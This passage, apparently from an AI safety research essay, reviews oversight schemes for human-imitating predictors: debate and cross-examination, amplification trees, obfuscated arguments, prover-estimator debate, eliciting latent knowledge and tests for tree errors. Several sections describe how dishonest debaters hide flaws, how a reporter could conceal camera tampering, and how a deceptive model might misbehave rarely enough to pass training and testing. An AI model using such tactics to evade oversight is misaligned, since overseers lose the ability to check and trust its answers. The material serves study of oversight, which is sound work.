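A model can also be inconsistent across conversations in a way that no single conversation reveals. Irving takes an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, without vouching for the economics, in which economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply responds weakly. A model could recommend stimulus to one person and a higher minimum wage to another, and tell each of them that supply responds in whichever way supports the recommendation.

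If both policies come up in the same debate, cross-examination can catch this. A debater goes back to the point where the two arguments separated and asks a copy of the opponent how strongly supply responds. Hubinger proposes extending the rule to separate debates through "cross-examination of the zeroth debater". A debater may question a copy of the first debater that has not yet seen the current question, and may cite any answer that conflicts with what the first debater has just said. Because the copy doesn't know which policy is under discussion, it can't tailor its view of supply to that policy.

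Cross-examination seems a real improvement for catching contradictions between two or three answers, provided that the opponent thinks of the right question. It would catch the contradiction in the travel times above if someone put the three claims side by side. It would probably fail when an inconsistency is too spread out to show to a human. Hubinger sees this limit in a related scheme where a model bets on what a human will come to believe, and he compares that scheme's need for short summaries to the n-way assumption. Cross-examination also tests only whether the answers agree, so a debater who gives the same wrong answer about supply in every conversation would pass.

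### Coherence in current models

Researchers have recently measured how consistent language models' probability judgements are with one another. Some of this work tests the operations that any scheme for splitting Prior(Z) would use, but none of it tests judgements about a large latent.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of a claim directly. The models were also asked for the probability of each state of some unknown, such as whether a news source is careful, and the probability of the claim in each state. Combining these probabilities should reproduce the direct answer. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the combined and direct answers differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. The hardest items were claims made up of two to five sub-claims that all had to be true, with the reliability of the sources described only in words. On these,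 the average gap would turn 50% into 69% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and into 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

So the best models handle very short conjunctions fairly well. But splitting did not improve the answers, as each model's combined answer was closer to the truth than its direct answer on only 39% to 49% of questions. The gap between the two was more useful as a warning of error, because answers with large gaps had roughly two to five times the error of answers with small ones. Measuring the gap requires no known answers, so a developer could use it to check parts of Z that nobody can verify. Some of the weaker models' inconsistencies also persisted when Potash reworded the questions, and they differed from item to item, so neither averaging nor a fixed correction would remove them.

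*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tests a whole set of probabilities at once. The researchers calculate the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's stated probabilities, which equals the largest change to any one probability needed to reach the nearest coherent set. In one case, a model gave 40% to a stock return falling in one range, 38% to the range next to it, and 82% to the two combined. Across 15 models answering one question at a time, the average discrepancy ranged from 0.2 to 20 percentage points. The discrepancy for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, grew when the researchers added questions about two stocks jointly.

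When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. This is encouraging for statements that fit in one prompt, but a person or copy working on one piece of Z is like the model answering the questions separately. The test also does not scale, because it has to consider every combination of outcomes that the questions distinguish. Nor does coherence make a forecast plausible, since, as Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

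Pairwise checks scale much better. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) used the internal activations of 12 models to estimate how well each belief holds up when another statement is assumed true, over roughly 700,000 to a million pairs per model and subject. This is close to what debater A needs in order to claim that nothing else in Z changes the husky sentence. The typical pair needed only a small adjustment to become coherent. Beliefs about where cities are stayed above the models' threshold for an average of 88% of the other statements (the median across models). Most such facts have no bearing on each other, so much of the remaining 12% is probably noise in the models or the measurement.

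However, coherent pairs do not guarantee a coherent whole. Suppose a model gives each of three statements a probability of 1/2, and gives any two of them a probability of 0 of being true together. The probabilities for any two statements are coherent, since they imply that exactly one of the two is true. But with all three, the probability that at least one is true would have to be 1.5, which is impossible.

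*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, by Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), comes closest to scoring a large set as a whole. They use the chain rule to define the coherence of a set of answers as the sum of the log-probabilities a model gives each answer after seeing the ones before it. To find coherent sets, they repeatedly pick one question and draw a new answer to it given the current answers to all the others. Under mild conditions, this process favours sets with a high joint probability without requiring that probability to be calculated or normalised. The proof assumes that the order of the answers makes no difference, which is only approximately true of language models.

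The method needs no n-way assumption because the model conditions on every other answer at once. But it favours a Z that has high joint probability under the pretrained model, and the purpose of learning the prior is to replace that model's prior with a human one. Replacing the model with f would restore the human standard only if f had learned how people judge one statement given everything else in Z, and nobody can provide examples of that when Z is large.

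## Testing whether the amplified judgement can be trusted

People can check individual steps of an amplified judgement, but a tree may return a bad answer even when nearly every step looks sound.

### Errors that reach the top

In the earlier tree of 1,000 leaf calls and 111 composition calls, each leaf answer passes through three levels of merging. If 1% of leaf answers are wrong, a run contains ten wrong leaves on average. If every error survives merging, all ten reach the top. If an error survives each level with probability 0.2, because merging usually corrects or omits it, then an average of 10 × 0.2³ = 0.08 leaf errors per run reach the top, or about one every 12 runs.

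The merges also introduce errors. At the same 1% rate, the 100 first-level merges add one error on average, which must pass through two more levels to reach the final answer. The ten second-level merges add 0.1 errors, which must pass through one more level, and the final merge adds 0.01. Together, the merges contribute 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07 errors to the final answer, almost as many as the 1,000 leaves. Checking a merge is therefore worth about eight times as much, on average, as checking a leaf.

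These calculations assume that the errors are independent. Merging often exposes a wrong leaf because neighbouring leaves contradict it, but copies of one predictor tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that on one question in 100 every copy misreads bushels as tonnes, and that on the other 99 no leaf is wrong. The average is still ten wrong leaves per run, but no neighbour contradicts them, so nearly all survive and the average number reaching the top is close to ten instead of 0.08. A majority vote among more copies would not help.

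A developer who knows only the 1% figure can't tell these two cases apart. Comparing copies can reveal unrelated errors, because the copies disagree, but it can't reveal errors they share. To find those, a person or a model with different tendencies has to read the original passage.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In some arguments, even an expert who knows that the conclusion is false can't say which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) repeatedly saw this when people debated physics problems before judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and the honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

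Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge product of two primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes, but the physics arguments contained no similar clue.

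They also give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a claim A that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater then splits each statement again, choosing the new claims so that a true statement splits into two true ones and a false statement into one true and one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves, every parent follows from its children, and only one leaf is false.

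Random checks help little with such an argument. If one false leaf among 1,000 can ruin it, a person has to check 950 leaves for a 95% chance of finding the false one. About 260 checks are enough if the argument fails only when at least ten leaves are false, and about 30 if it fails only when at least 100 are false. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only when it has many flaws. They believe that many important decisions have no justification of either sort.

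A judge who rejected every long and fragile argument would also reject some honest ones. In the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable. One commenter suggested making both debaters write out their whole argument in terms the judge understands, and then quote from each other's arguments. This works if the argument is short enough to write down, but it may not be. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI can become far too long when every step has to be something a person can judge.

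Amplification has the same problem, even when no participant is dishonest. According to a reply in the discussion of *Debate update*, the equivalent is a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. Suppose the person forecasting wheat exports asks each of 40 copies whether its part of the library contains an exception to the rain rule, and each replies "probably not" because it can't tell. That tree looks much like one in which all 40 copies can answer the question, and people can't always distinguish the two without unpacking the whole tree.

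### Prover-estimator debate

In the original debate protocol, an honest debater had to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which they only have to give sensible odds on where it might be. The prover, Alice, splits up the question, and the estimator, Bob, assigns probabilities:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely he thinks it is that the correct answer is yes.
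2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over which subclaims are true.
4. A random draw from that distribution marks each subclaim true or false. The rules work out what answer to the question those marks imply and compare it with Bob's earlier probability. Alice gains if the difference is in the direction she named, and loses if it is in the other direction.
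5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the procedure repeats from step 2 with that subclaim as the question.
6. At the lowest level, human judgement replaces the random draw.

Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's. Suppose one of the q subclaims is false and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 1/q probability of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is most likely true, so Bob is off by only 1/q and she gains very little. If Alice had known which subclaim was false, she could have earned more by picking it.

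The protocol suits human-imitating predictors, because the correct answer is defined as whatever follows from human judgements at the bottom of the tree. The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of levels. If Alice can correctly answer every question in her own decomposition, and the decomposition is stable in a sense explained below, then an honest Alice expects a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, on all but a small share of questions. And for every strategy Alice might use, honest or not, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to at most

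$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta$$

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. An Alice who is right half the time therefore gets at most about half of what an honest Alice can expect, so training that raises her payoff to the honest level also has to make her accurate.

The number ρ measures how fragile an argument is. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main answer changes with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. When a step needs all q of its subclaims to be true, ρ equals q, because error probabilities of ε for each subclaim can add up to qε for the main answer. With d levels of subclaims, the number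 of debates needed before training receives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d, compared with q^d when Bob picks subclaims at random. With ten subclaims per step and three levels, that is about 64 debates for arguments like the drug example and 1,000 for arguments in which every subclaim must be true.

The conditions are demanding. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), which is about 1,500 for three subclaims and over ten billion for ten. That is only an upper bound, but it favours narrow trees, and in a narrow tree ρ has little room to be smaller than q. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him with a procedure that nobody could run, since each step requires the true answers, so actual training would have to find him some other way. And the theorem concerns payoffs averaged over many questions, not the verdict in any one debate.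 (The first version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. These are the definitions from the corrected version of July 2026.)

If an honest argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account of the work, that this makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Barnes replied there that the mathematics impressed her, but that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition. Her original question was how to tell honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, and rejecting both doesn't answer it. She also pointed out that arguments in which errors accumulate, such as proofs, fall outside the stability condition. This is a problem for Prior(Z), which requires every statement in a library to be true.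 A forecast that rests on many separate pieces of evidence is more likely to meet the condition, although Brown-Cohen and Irving regard it as an open question when people can tell that their evidence is independent.

Alice and Bob must also know the same things. Irving expects that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against, so he assumes that they are the same model or similar ones, and that Bob can look at Alice's reasoning or context. Charlie Steiner asked what happens if the human judges share a bias, such as rating every negative-sounding claim as improbable. Irving answered that the full tree would then be wrong even if someone evaluated every branch, and that debate is only a faster way of evaluating that tree. He considers this a big issue, for example when using such methods to supervise automated safety research, because people love to be optimistic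 that a new safety scheme will work.

### Knowledge that the tree never receives

A tree can also return a bad answer even when every person and every copy in it does their part well, because none of them had access to a fact that matters. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), explores this problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a series of actions. Another part, the reporter, answers people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. ARC wants these answers to reflect the predictor's information about the vault. But if people label the training examples by watching the video, a reporter that says what a person would conclude from the video does just as well in training.

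One strategy in ARC's report uses amplification or debate to improve people's understanding, so that they can label harder cases correctly. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that these helpers are honest and work as well as possible. Its counterexample is that gradient descent, which trains the predictor, may acquire some knowledge more efficiently than anything resembling science. A future version of AlphaFold might predict how proteins fold using much less compute than a model that could also explain why each one folds as it does. A reporter could then answer from the best understanding that people can reach with the available resources, and every training label would agree with it. If the AI later tampers with the camera using physics that people don't understand, that reporter will say the diamond is safe.

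For learning the prior, this would mean that a network fitted to D has learned something that isn't in Z. Inspecting the tree can't reveal this, but a developer might detect it by setting aside some of the recorded questions and checking whether the fitted network predicts their answers better than f does with the best Z. A persistent gap would suggest that Z is missing something. Finding no gap would be only mildly reassuring, because the missing knowledge may affect few of the recorded questions and many of the new ones.

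One reply is that the counterexample is only a plausible worst case. ARC is looking for a method that needs few resources beyond those for training the unsafe system, so a developer willing to use far more might avoid the problem. Another reply is imitative generalisation, which doesn't require waiting for science to discover the best background model. ARC objects that the best such model may not contain anything that corresponds to a diamond. In the wheat example, Z might forecast exports perfectly from quantities that don't include a harvest, so people couldn't use it to find out whether there will be enough to eat.

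ARC thinks that understanding a model someone has already found may be far quicker than discovering it, and that the right match between the model's parts and familiar things might be obvious once people see it. But ARC also wants an account of how people would know that a match is right, and the report contains none that ARC considers adequate.

Other replies add a penalty meant to single out bad reporters. *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a reporter that imitates people gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. The counterexample is a reporter that picks at random among the answers that fit the video. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related ways of steering models on tasks beyond human supervision, including training on easy cases in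 the hope that the behaviour carries over to hard ones. No technique performed reliably on all three of their challenges.

### Failures too rare to sample

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, asked Christiano whether training f on a random sample of the questions it will later answer is enough to make it safe. Suppose people answer N questions for training and f then answers 10N more from the same pool. Its behaviour can't depend on which stage it is in, but it could still give a catastrophic answer to each question with probability 1/(10N). It would then have about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophe, and about a 63% chance of causing at least one afterwards.

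Christiano agreed that a representative sample bounds only the average quality of the answers. Hubinger, siding with Kokotajlo, said that such samples help a lot because they guarantee the right behaviour in the limit of infinite data. With finite data, training can still produce a deceptive model that misbehaves a small percentage of the time. Christiano sees this as a separate problem that his scheme at least makes it possible to work on. Developers can search for inputs that make a model fail and train on those, but only if they can recognise a failure. He argued that without something like Z, they would not know whether an answer about the future was good.

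Testing has the same limitation. If 10,000 randomly chosen answers contain no failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 failures in a million answers. A tree makes rare failures more common because each answer depends on many calls. If one call in a million fails badly, a tree of 1,111 calls contains a bad failure about once in every 900 questions. A later merge may catch the failure, unless the call that failed was the final merge.

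### A test procedure

Four tests together cover a good part of what can go wrong when a tree reads a long text. The numbers are again invented.

1. **Compare split and whole readings.** Choose texts that people can read in full, such as reports of 10,000 words, and have at least two people answer the same question about each. Run the tree on the same texts with smaller chunks and smaller groups, so that it has as many levels as in real use. For example, 27 chunks of about 370 words, merged three at a time, give three levels. If two readers agree with each other 80% of the time and the tree agrees with a reader 70% of the time, splitting has probably cost about ten points. A gap of that size could easily be chance with 100 texts, but not with 400.
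2. **Move the chunk boundaries.** Run the tree several times with the same boundaries to see how much the answer varies by itself, then shift every boundary by half a chunk. Someone who had read everything would give the same answer wherever the cuts fell, so any extra variation is an error. If the wheat forecast jumps from 16% to 40%, one set of cuts has probably separated two passages that belong together.
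3. **Plant a fact that matters only across chunks.** Add the passage about irrigation pumps to a library that lacks it, written in the style of the surrounding text. If a person who sees both this passage and the rain rule would forecast 40%, so should the tree, wherever the passage is. Put it next to the rain rule first, then in another chunk of the same group, then in a distant branch. The point at which the forecast stops responding shows which level loses the fact. As a control, plant a passage that has no bearing on exports, which should change nothing.
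4. **Trace a claim to its leaf.** Take a claim from the final answer and follow it down to the passage it came from. In a tree with three levels of merging, this takes four checks for a claim that rests on one passage. It finds claims that a model invented or distorted, but not omissions. To find those, start from randomly chosen passages and follow them upward, asking at each merge whether anything important was left out.

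Moving the boundaries is the easiest of these tests to run on a very large latent because it needs no human answers, but it can't detect an error that every copy makes wherever the cuts fall. Comparing with whole readings can detect such an error if the readers don't make it too, but only on texts short enough to read. A theme that builds up over a thousand pages may have no equivalent in a report of 10,000 words. Tracing claims will find the one false leaf of an obfuscated argument only by luck.

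Passing every test with planted facts shows only that a tree can combine the kinds of fact its testers thought of. *Eliciting latent knowledge* illustrates this limit with a strategy in which a person operates the vault and tries to fool other people who are watching. The operator knows what really happened, so the labels are correct even when a trick deceives the observers. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that recognises every trick a person could devise but misses those that only the AI could devise.

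### Finding and repairing the faulty step

A tree that fails one of these tests at least leaves a record of how it failed. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe how researchers at Ought, the non-profit behind factored cognition, used such records to improve programs that answered questions about scientific papers:

1. Start with a simple split. To find out what placebo a clinical trial used, for example, one step finds the most relevant section and a second step extracts the answer from it.
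2. Run the program on papers for which the correct answer is known.
3. Score the results.
4. For each failure, look through the record of every call to find the step responsible. The first step may have chosen the wrong section, or the second may have misread the right one.
5. Repair that step by splitting it further, giving it more context or changing its instructions, and return to step 2.

For the placebo question, one possible repair was to list the experiments in the paper first and then ask about each one separately. Reppert and colleagues compared the repaired programs with simpler baselines on papers they had held back for testing:

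| Task | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the placebo in a clinical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Judging whether participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about papers on language processing | 38% | 69% |

Ought's developers attribute most of the improvement to the model making better use of long texts, so current models would probably gain less from the same repairs. The method of finding the faulty step doesn't depend on the model, but it requires correct answers, which the developers always had. For a human-imitating predictor, answers from people who have read the whole text could be used instead. Repairing the tree until its forecasts matched the recorded outcomes would break the rule that f learns only from human judgement.

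Checking the answers to sub-questions is not enough to show that the final answer is right. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Press and others in which models got about 40% of compound questions wrong among those whose sub-questions they had all answered correctly. Models made this error less often when they answered follow-up questions one at a time. A distilled predictor could have the same weakness, so its answers also need to be compared with the tree's.

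More recently, researchers have discussed what a convincing test with people would involve. In the replies to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Irving said that experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes would prefer experiments in which well-trained judges spend a long time on each case and are expected to get the right answer very reliably. Experiments that only try to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many cases, which encourages researchers to use quick, shallow ones.

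Jacob Pfau suggested a test in which two debaters can read a textbook and the judge cannot. They debate whether the book uses one particular theorem to prove another. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is correct, so checking its logic won't settle the question. The judge has to use arguments about what makes a proof natural or clear to decide which proof the book is more likely to contain. Prover-estimator debate needs independent evidence to make an argument stable, but Pfau admitted he didn't know what such evidence would look like in this test.
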